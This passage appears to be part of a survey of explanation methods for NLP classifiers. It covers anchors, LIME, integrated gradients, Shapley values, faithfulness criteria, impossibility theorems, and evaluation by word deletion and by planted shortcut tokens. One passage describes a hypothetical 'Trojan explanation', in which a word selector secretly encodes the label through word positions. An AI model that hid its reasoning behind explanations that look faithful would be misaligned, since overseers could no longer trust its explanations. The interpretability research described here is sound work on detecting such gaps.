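A precision of 0.95 applies to the altered texts that the program samples, not to texts that people write. If the program replaced each word of "not good" in only 5 percent of versions, "not" would remain in the other 95 percent, so even "good" would qualify as an anchor for the negative label.

In Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a logistic regression classifier gives a negative label to a review that calls a film a "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Five ways of replacing words in the review produce five different anchors, all with high precision.

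| Replacement | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder "UNK" | "flashy" | 0.99 |
| Similar words | "exercise", "vapid" | 0.99 |
| Similar words, favouring the closest | "exercise", "flashy" | 1.00 |
| Language model, all gaps at once | "exercise", "flashy", "opaque" | 0.95 |
| Language model, one gap at a time | "flashy", "exercise", "vapid" | 0.96 |

Some of the variation may come from chance, since the page shows one run of each method. But the placeholder would also tend to give a shorter anchor, because it can only remove words, while the other methods can add praise. When a language model's replacements changed the label to positive, one version called the film "deeply enjoyable" and another "highly imaginative". A reader who took the first anchor to mean that reviews containing "flashy" are almost always classified as negative would be relying on texts full of placeholders.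 Lopardo and colleagues found that using BERT to fill the gaps took ten times as long and produced longer anchors.

Precision is also an average, so it allows exceptions. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) used verification software to check whether any small change to the words outside an anchor could alter the label. They tested small sentiment networks on film reviews and tweets, letting each word's embedding vary within a box around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours. The anchors had an average precision between 0.97 and 0.996, but only 0 to 12.5 percent passed the check. This test is stricter than swapping in real words, because the boxes also contain points that match no word. They acknowledge that anchors were never meant to pass it.

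Their own method finds the smallest set of words that does pass. This set is a version of the minimal sufficient subset, one of two notions of a correct explanation that the next section discusses. The stronger guarantee can make an explanation useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest such set was the whole review when each embedding could move by just 0.1.

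### Long anchors and slow searches

Ordinary anchors can become very long too, especially when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model placed a man in the higher income group with a probability of 0.57. Almost any change to his data reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of his twelve features. This anchor showed little except that the case was borderline, and they suggest that LIME may be more informative for such predictions. Two anchors can also conflict. A review containing "not", "bad" and "good" satisfies both the "not bad" anchor for a positive label and the "not good" anchor for a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, and recommend investigating them or raising the precision threshold.

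The time the search takes has become a more serious obstacle with large language models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The standard search took an average of 513 seconds per review, which the paper's method reduced to 59 seconds by reusing earlier results. When the method explains a text from scratch, it also stores a short, less precise rule for that text. For a similar text, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text, such as "nice" with "best", and then adds words until the precision reaches 0.95.

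The faster method needed 87 percent fewer samples and achieved nearly the same precision, but the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words. Coverage, the share of one review's altered versions to which an anchor applies rather than the share of all reviews, fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues also report setting δ to 0.6, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Formally, a δ of 0.6 requires only 40 percent confidence that an anchor's precision reaches 0.95.

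## What a faithful explanation would be, and what attributions cannot show

The four methods gave different results for "good" in "not good", although the arithmetic was correct in each case. We can't call any of these results wrong without first defining a correct explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which earlier work often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

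Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a second network, trained on explanations written by people, that produces a justification for each of the classifier's predictions. Its justifications resemble human explanations but need not reflect how the classifier made its predictions. They worry especially about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

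Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider the opposite case in a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. In networks like the one by Lei and colleagues, a selector passes a few words to a predictor. Researchers usually call these words a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could itself choose the label and signal it by position, such as by picking words from the beginning of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. The predictor would then need only the words' positions, and readers would learn nothing from the words themselves.

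Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained another classifier to guess such a network's label from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' network, the guesses were right for 69 percent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 50 percent by chance. Nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using these positions, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

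The newsgroup classifier relied on an absurd shortcut, the word "Posting", so an accurate explanation of it looks absurd too. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, or comparing explanations with words that people have marked as important, because both measure what the model should have done. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Suppose a program highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn which predictions to trust, but the highlighting would not show how the classifier made them.

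This leaves the question of what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, but they identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they list without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
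- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Implementation invariance depends on the first assumption, which anyone who defends LRP as a description of a network's internal steps has to reject. The toy classifier violates the third assumption, because the contribution of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. No method that assigns one number to each word can fully describe such a classifier.

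Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test of faithfulness, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it on some inputs. They think collecting counterexamples is unproductive, and propose grading how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Numerical measures of faithfulness, most of which involve deleting words, are meant to provide such grades.

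### Two correct explanations of one prediction

Camburu uses a classifier that consists of four rules to show that the difficulty remains even when we know exactly how the model works. The classifier's score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral.

- If the text contains "very good", return 0.9.
- Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
- Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
- Otherwise, return 0.

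For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the score is 0.7. One way to explain it is with Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all orders in which the words can join the text. The formula for word i in a text of n words is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other words and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

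Only "good" and "nice" can affect this score, so we need to consider only two orders. If "good" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.6, and "nice" then adds 0.1. If "nice" comes first, it adds 0.7 and "good" adds nothing. The average contribution over the two orders is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 for "nice" and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for "good".

A minimal sufficient subset is a set of words that gives the same output on its own, while no smaller set within it does. For this sentence, it is the single word "nice".

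Both explanations are correct. The program returned its answer at the rule for "nice" and never reached the rule for "good", which is a reason to leave "good" out. But without "nice", "good" would have kept the score at 0.6, so someone who wants to know what supports the high score has reason to include it.

The two explanations differ more for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Three words affect the score, and they can be added to the text in six orders. The table shows how much each word adds to the score.

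| Order | "very" | "good" | "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

By Shapley values, "nice" is about three times as important as "very", but the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good", without "nice". Camburu calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation because they average over versions of the text with words missing. The minimal sufficient subset is, in Camburu's terms, a pointwise explanation because it concerns what the model used on this text.

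Each kind of explanation can leave out something important. The Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" don't show whether the classifier needed both words. A different classifier that returned 0.7 for the two words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone would have the same Shapley values, even though it does need both. The minimal sufficient subset would differ between the two classifiers.

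Minimal sufficient subsets leave out words whose effects cancel. Camburu imagines a model that rates beers by adding up the sentiment towards each aspect. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the three aspects contribute 1, 0.6 and −0.6, for a total of 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" already give 1, so the subset omits smell and taste, although the model used all three aspects. Shapley values include every aspect, but they are 0.03 for "taste", 0.15 for "smell" and 0.12 for "appearance", even though the model adds up all three aspects in the same way.

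Removing words can also create effects unrelated to the original prediction. Another of Camburu's models rates only the smell, and connects each opinion word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". Yet "Tastes" has a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar". When "Tastes" is missing, the model connects "horrible" to the smell and the score falls to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets credit for preventing a mistake that the model makes only when words are removed. The minimal sufficient subset, "peculiar" and "smell", is the more sensible explanation here.

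### What each method aims at

Camburu groups integrated gradients, LRP and LIME with Shapley values, as methods whose attributions are meant to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. Anchors belongs with explanations based on minimal sufficient subsets. This division is a good first guide, but the methods in the first group don't all measure the same thing.

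LIME is the closest to a neighbourhood explanation if its kernel is wide. If it weights all versions of Camburu's first sentence equally, its coefficients are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", the same as the Shapley values. With a very narrow kernel, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.1 and 0, so LIME nearly omits "good", which the minimal sufficient subset also omits.

Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values on the toy classifier but not on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line between the two points, so the slope with respect to x₂ is zero. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values. In either order, the first change leaves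 the output at 0 because the other input is still 0, and the second raises it to 1, so each input gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, regarded the choice between these answers as subjective.

The minimal sufficient subset contains both inputs, since setting either to 0 makes the output 0. Integrated gradients singles out only the input that sets the limit, which may look like a pointwise explanation but leaves out an input the output depends on. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean the model would give the same answer without that input.

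LRP fits neither notion. It uses only the actual text, so it does not average over a neighbourhood, and its results aren't minimal sufficient subsets.

Anchors is close to the pointwise notion, but an anchor has to preserve the label when some of the other words are present, not only when they are all missing. Suppose a classifier labels a text positive if it has more good words than bad ones, and the text is "good, bad, great". "Good" alone is a minimal sufficient subset. But its precision as an anchor is only 0.75 if each other word is kept half the time, because the label changes when "bad" is kept and "great" is removed.

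### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail completely for a large family of methods. Two functions of a single input are enough to see why:

f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions x and 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference in output, and x is the only input, so it gets an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the first function has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 3 − 4 = −1, so a slight increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that the output is insensitive to x either. The function x − x² is 0 at both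 points, so x gets an attribution of 0, yet the slope at x = 1 is −1.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because adding functions of other features leaves the attribution of x at 1.

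Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on statistical tests. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all models that fit the second. For every complete and linear method, and every way of using its attributions,

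specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere. By completeness, a single feature's attribution depends on the value of its function at the baseline. If the baseline is outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, the function can change direction between the input and the baseline and reach whatever baseline value produces the desired attribution. A model that rises near the input and one that falls can therefore have identical attributions, and no test based on the attributions can tell them apart. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include such functions, as ReLU networks are. Linear models can't change direction in this way, and their attributions are reliable.

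The plain slope does answer the question for a sufficiently small change, because that is what it measures. For this purpose, it is better than integrated gradients, which was designed to improve on it. In "not good", for instance, the slope for "good" is negative, although integrated gradients gives the word a positive attribution.

A guarantee about the worst model in a class may not apply to the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differed from the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature up or down by a tenth of its range. Integrated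 gradients and SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, were close to chance in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the images. They did not test text classifiers.

For text, a slight change to an embedding usually produces no word, and users are more likely to ask what would happen if a word were missing. If removing a word means setting it to the baseline, the theorem does not directly apply, because it assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. But a single interaction between words, as in "not good", is enough for attributions to mislead users about removal as well.

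Of the four methods, the theorem covers only integrated gradients. LIME is not complete, because its surrogate doesn't have to match the classifier at the text being explained. Anchors doesn't return attributions. LRP doesn't fit the theorem's definitions, because it has no baseline and can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function.

Methods that the theorem does not cover can also be unreliable. In the one-input example, conservation also forces LRP to assign the whole score of 1 to x for both functions, provided the network has no constants to absorb part of it. The text version of LIME also gives x a coefficient of 1 for both functions, because it only compares the word's presence with its absence. That coefficient correctly describes the effect of removing x, but not the effect of changing it slightly.

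### When words are interchangeable

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved another theorem and checked the proof with the program Lean. When features are interchangeable, no ranking by importance can have all three of the following properties.

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
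- Complete: the ranking decides between every two features, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

To prove this, suppose one training run produces a model that gives word A a higher attribution than word B, and another run produces a model that does the opposite. A complete ranking must rank one word above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models. But the second model gives B the higher attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

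The result depends mainly on the assumption that both kinds of model exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that this assumption holds whenever swapping two features leaves the data statistically unchanged and the training procedure treats them alike. For every model that favours one feature, there is then an equally accurate model that favours the other, and training is equally likely to produce either.

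Some words are nearly interchangeable as predictors. If "Los" and "Angeles" always occurred together in the training texts, a linear classifier could give a weight of 1 to "Los" and 0 to "Angeles", the reverse, or 0.5 to each, and its scores on those texts would be the same. Attributions would rank "Los" first for one classifier and "Angeles" first for another, and each ranking would be faithful to its classifier. A user would be wrong to conclude from the first ranking that "Los" was the better predictor of the label, because the two words predict it equally well in those texts and the difference in weight is an accident of training.

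This result is less troubling for someone who wants to know what one particular classifier does. They need the ranking to be faithful to that classifier, but don't need it to be stable across classifiers that were never used. The conflict arises when people use a model's explanation to learn about the data, or expect it to remain valid after the model is retrained.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up a complete ranking of features. Their method trains many models independently, averages their attributions and reports a tie between features that the average does not separate. They put the rate of reversed rankings below 1 percent with 25 or more models. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may be unfaithful to the classifier in use, and training a large text classifier 25 times takes a lot of computation.

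Ties can also be the right answer for a single model. In Camburu's example "Tastes good, refreshing", a model that rates taste by the strongest opinion gives 0.6 for "good" alone, for "refreshing" alone and for both. Both words have a Shapley value of 0.1. The two minimal sufficient subsets are "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing". A method that returns only one of these subsets wrongly suggests that the other opinion word was unimportant.

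### When an explanation rules something out

The theorem about attributions depends on how flexible the models are, which suggests that explanations of simpler models might be more useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) made this idea precise. If a user knows that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees of any depth, and sees its output for one input, many models in the class would fit. The explanation narrows these to the ones that would also have received that explanation.

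They call the explanation informative if this narrowing restricts what the model can do elsewhere. On a random sample of other inputs, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that was previously possible. The table shows some of their results.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast |
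| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchors with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchors with precision 1 | – | Decision trees of any depth |

The negative results all arise because different functions can have the same explanation. The slope at one point doesn't restrict a function's values elsewhere if the function can change direction immediately afterwards. Similarly, a sufficiently deep tree can give any outputs on the sample and still have the required Shapley values or precision because of its behaviour at other points. Collecting any finite number of slopes or Shapley values doesn't help. An anchor with a precision of 1 is different because it identifies a whole region in which the label is certain.

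This definition is demanding because it counts only possibilities that the explanation excludes with certainty. Under it, an anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative for deep trees, yet a user who draws a random input from the anchor's region can still expect the original label 95 percent of the time. That is useful to know, even though it doesn't guarantee the label of any particular input. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

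They also prove their results only for tabular data, and the result for anchors does not carry over directly to text. If ten words lie outside an anchor and a program either keeps each one or replaces it with a placeholder, there are 1,024 versions. If all are equally likely, a precision of at least 0.95 means that at most 51 have a different label, so any 52 versions must include one with the original label. The anchor therefore rules out some possibilities, but only for texts with placeholders, not for new reviews.

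According to Günther and colleagues, an explanation should come with information about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. Users rarely have such a limit for large text classifiers. The verification method of La Malfa and colleagues provides a similar guarantee for small networks, but sometimes only by including every word in the explanation.

### Stating the question first

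Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summary statistics. An attribution method reduces a complicated function to a short list, much as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number. Neither the mean nor the median is better at summarising data in general, because each answers a different question and has known limitations. Bordt and colleagues want researchers to treat explanation methods the same way, and to state which question a method answers before anyone uses it.

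By this standard they consider anchors a success, since it is clear what an anchor means and that it applies only to a particular region. They are more critical of attributions. These methods are supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Users then supply their own interpretations, such as taking an attribution of zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues found an example of this in a study of cancer trials, in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival estimate.

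This criticism holds for "importance", but Shapley values, at least, are the answer to a well-defined question. However, as Camburu notes, people may find such an average hard to interpret and just look at the signs and relative sizes. Few users of a sentiment classifier want to know an average over all possible fragments of a review. They may have a simpler question, and each of the following has an exact answer for the toy classifier.

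| Question about "not good" | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the score if "good" goes? | Delete it and run the classifier again | It rises from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| What happens if "good" becomes slightly stronger? | Compute the slope | It falls, at a rate of 0.2 |
| What does "good" add on average, over both orders? | Compute the Shapley value | +0.1 |
| Which words alone keep the label negative? | Find a minimal sufficient subset | "not" |

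The positive and negative answers for "good" no longer conflict, because they belong to different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem. They recommend answering a precise question directly, by running the model on altered inputs. This always works if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, but it may take many runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5 percent can shift the output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a shift with a probability of over 90 percent, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Measuring the effect of deleting one word from one text takes only one additional run.

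Direct tests are limited too, because someone must already suspect a particular word. Users of the newsgroup classifier had no obvious reason to test "Posting" until LIME listed it. An attribution can help find such a word even if its sign and size are unreliable. Deleting the word from a few hundred messages would then show how much the classifier depends on it.

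## Testing explanations by deleting words and by planting a known cause

Researchers also use deletion to grade explanation methods. If a method finds the words that mattered most, deleting those words should change the prediction more than deleting others. But a text with missing words is unlike the training data, which makes a change in the output hard to interpret. In a second kind of test, researchers already know some of the reasons for a classifier's predictions, either because they planted a shortcut in the training data or because the network's design shows which words it ignored.

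### Three measures and a curve

Suppose an explanation selects a set of words R as the reason for a prediction, and let s be the classifier's probability for the label it predicted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

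comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should keep the probability high, and high comprehensiveness, because deleting words that the classifier relied on should lower the probability. If a method returns attributions, R is usually the few words with the highest values.

A third measure, infidelity, tests the attributions themselves. It treats the sum of some words' attributions as a forecast of how far the score will fall without those words. If φ_i is the attribution of word i and the test deletes a randomly chosen set of words D, then

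infidelity = E[(Σ_{i in D} φ_i − (s(x) − s(x without D)))²]

where E is the average over the random choice of D. A perfect forecast gives 0.

The toy classifier labels "not good" negative with a score of 0.9. Its score for the negative label is 0.7 on "not", 0.1 on "good" and 0.5 on the empty text. If the explanation is "not", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it is "good", the two values swap. "Not" does better on both measures. The two measures always give the same ranking when the explanation is one word of a two-word text, because keeping one word means deleting the other.

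Infidelity can also distinguish between attributions that rank the words in the same order. For the negative label, integrated gradients gives "not" +0.5 and "good" −0.1, while the leave-one-out scores are +0.8 and +0.2. (The signs are the reverse of those in earlier sections, which explained the positive score.)

| Words deleted | Actual fall in score | Forecast by integrated gradients | Forecast by leave-one-out |
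|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "good" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The choice of deletions in an infidelity test can determine which method scores best. If the test deletes only single words, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients 0.09. If it uses all three deletions equally often, leave-one-out has 0.12 and integrated gradients 0.06. The lowest possible infidelity on the second test is 0.04, with scores of +0.6 for "not" and 0 for "good". Apart from their signs, these scores equal the coefficients of the surrogate that Koriche and colleagues force to match the classifier at the explained text, because that surrogate minimises the same squared error.

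Deletion curves avoid the choice of a fixed set R. The test deletes words one after another, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the score after each step. A common summary is the average fall over the first L steps:

average fall = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ_{k=0}^{L} [s(x) − s(x without the top k words)]

For "not good", deleting "not" first gives falls of 0, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.4. Deleting "good" first gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.2. Any method that ranks "not" above "good" gets the 0.4 average, whatever sign it gives "good", so this test cannot settle the disagreement between integrated gradients and leave-one-out. An insertion curve instead starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked words first, which should make the score rise quickly.

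### Scores for methods on text classifiers

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied ten such measures to nine explanation methods. They tested the methods on an LSTM and a transformer, using both IMDb film reviews and AG News articles for each model. The table shows five of the methods and their average rank over the ten measures, where 1 is best and 9 is worst.

| Method | IMDb: LSTM | IMDb: transformer | AG News: LSTM | AG News: transformer |
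|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Size of slopes | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

DeepFaith, the paper's own method, is a network that learns to produce explanations. Guo and colleagues trained it partly on explanations from the other methods, keeping only those that scored well on these same ten measures, so its good results are unsurprising. On AG News it only tied with leave-one-out, which needs no training. Leave-one-out also has an advantage, because it scores words by deleting them and most of the measures delete words too.

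The LIME results are weak evidence about the method because Guo and colleagues ran it with 10 samples per text instead of the default 5,000. They ran integrated gradients with 20 steps from a zero baseline, tested LRP only on images and did not test anchors.

The average ranks also hide contradictions between the deletion and insertion curves. For the transformer on IMDb, LIME was second worst of the nine methods on deletion but second best on insertion. Leave-one-out did well on deletion and tied for last on insertion. A user who looked at only the deletion curve would therefore choose a different method from one who looked at only the insertion curve.

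### A fall in score with two possible causes

When the score falls after a deletion, the classifier may have relied on the deleted words, or the remaining text may be so unusual that the output no longer means much. Comprehensiveness cannot distinguish between these causes. Sufficiency has the same problem, but worse, because it usually keeps only a few words.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention an applicant says the state violated. They added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes, and explained the predictions with SHAP.

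The penalty changed neither accuracy nor fairness between demographic groups, but it made sufficiency worse for all five random starts. A control version of the penalty, built from shuffled word pairs, had the same effect. The worse sufficiency scores could mean either that SHAP described the new classifiers less accurately or that the classifiers reacted differently to fragments of a case.

### Questions cut down to one word

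Classifiers can also be too confident about fragments of text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure they call input reduction. It uses gradients to estimate which word matters least, deletes that word, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. It also tries alternatives among the five least important words to find the shortest possible text.

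They applied it to three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph, answering a question about an image, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The program shortened only the question or the second sentence.

In one example, the model read a paragraph about how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Deleting words reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which counts as better than the complete question's 0.

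Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly both before and after shortening. They showed the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another.

| Task | People's score, original | People's score, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Question about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
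| Neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Second sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, which measures how much the workers' answers overlapped with the right ones. The workers also compared each shortened text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They showed little preference between the two, except with questions about images, where they modestly preferred the shortened text to the randomly cut one.

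These results show that the fragments mean little to people, but they may still be faithful explanations, since a model may rely on something that people find absurd. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be unsure about an input that belongs to no label. When they gave 150 of the shortened sentences to a second network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3 percent of the time, which suggests that some fragments contain real patterns from the training data.

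In either case, good sufficiency is weak evidence that the selected words had a special role, because many other sets of words might pass the same test. A researcher should at least compare the score with those of random sets of the same size.

Deletion curves usually fix the order of the words at the start, but input reduction also shows that a ranking that is correct for the full text can be wrong for the shortened texts on which the curve tests it. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only one supposedly unimportant word had been removed in between.

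### Training classifiers to handle missing words

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by training their models further. The training rewarded the right answer on normal examples and an even spread of probability over all answers on shortened ones. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average shortened question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The question about Tesla was now shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened examples did not bring these benefits.

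Hase and colleagues prepared a classifier another way, by including texts with gaps in its ordinary training. A deletion test on such a classifier is easier to interpret because the classifier's accuracy depends much less on how the words are removed. But neither this method nor the correction by Feng and colleagues helps with a classifier already in use.

Hooker and colleagues instead deleted the features that a method ranked highest in every training and test image, trained a new classifier on what remained, and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with gaps, a large loss of accuracy means that the deleted features carried information that the others did not.

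Training a new network after deleting words tests the data more than the original classifier. Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together and the classifier uses only "Los". An explanation that highlights "Los" is faithful, but deleting the word everywhere does not reduce accuracy, because the new network can learn from "Angeles". Madsen and colleagues applied an iterative version of the procedure to LSTM text classifiers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that how well a method performs depends on the task.

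### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues put a shortcut into the training data, confirmed that the classifier had learned it, and checked whether explanations pointed to it. They wanted a test that did not depend on how a classifier reacts to missing words. Earlier comparisons had used substitutes for the truth, such as human judgement, gradients or changes in probability, and had recommended different methods.

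They invented tokens that don't occur in real text and used them in three kinds of shortcut.

- Single token: one token means the label is 0, and another means it is 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. When a review contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", for example, BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of it. Neither number alone would reveal the verdict, and their order matters.

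To create the training data, Bastings and colleagues copied some of the real examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the shortcut. This made each collection 20 percent larger. For the two more complex shortcuts, they also inserted a single special token into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

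The experiments used film reviews from SST and IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate, the level of chance. No other words in these texts could have predicted the label, so the special tokens must have determined the output.

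A method's precision is the share of its highest-ranked tokens that are special tokens, counting the top token in each text for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. The table averages precision over the three collections. Integrated gradients starts from the raw score here, and LIME uses 3,000 samples and replaces words with the placeholder for unknown words.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
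|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: size of slopes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT: integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT: integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT: integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LSTM: size of slopes | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

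The simplest method, "size of slopes", worked best for BERT. It computes the slope for every number in a token's embedding, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The result is never negative, so it doesn't show which label a token supports, and some researchers had dismissed the method for that reason. Averaging the slopes instead lets positive and negative ones cancel, and precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46.

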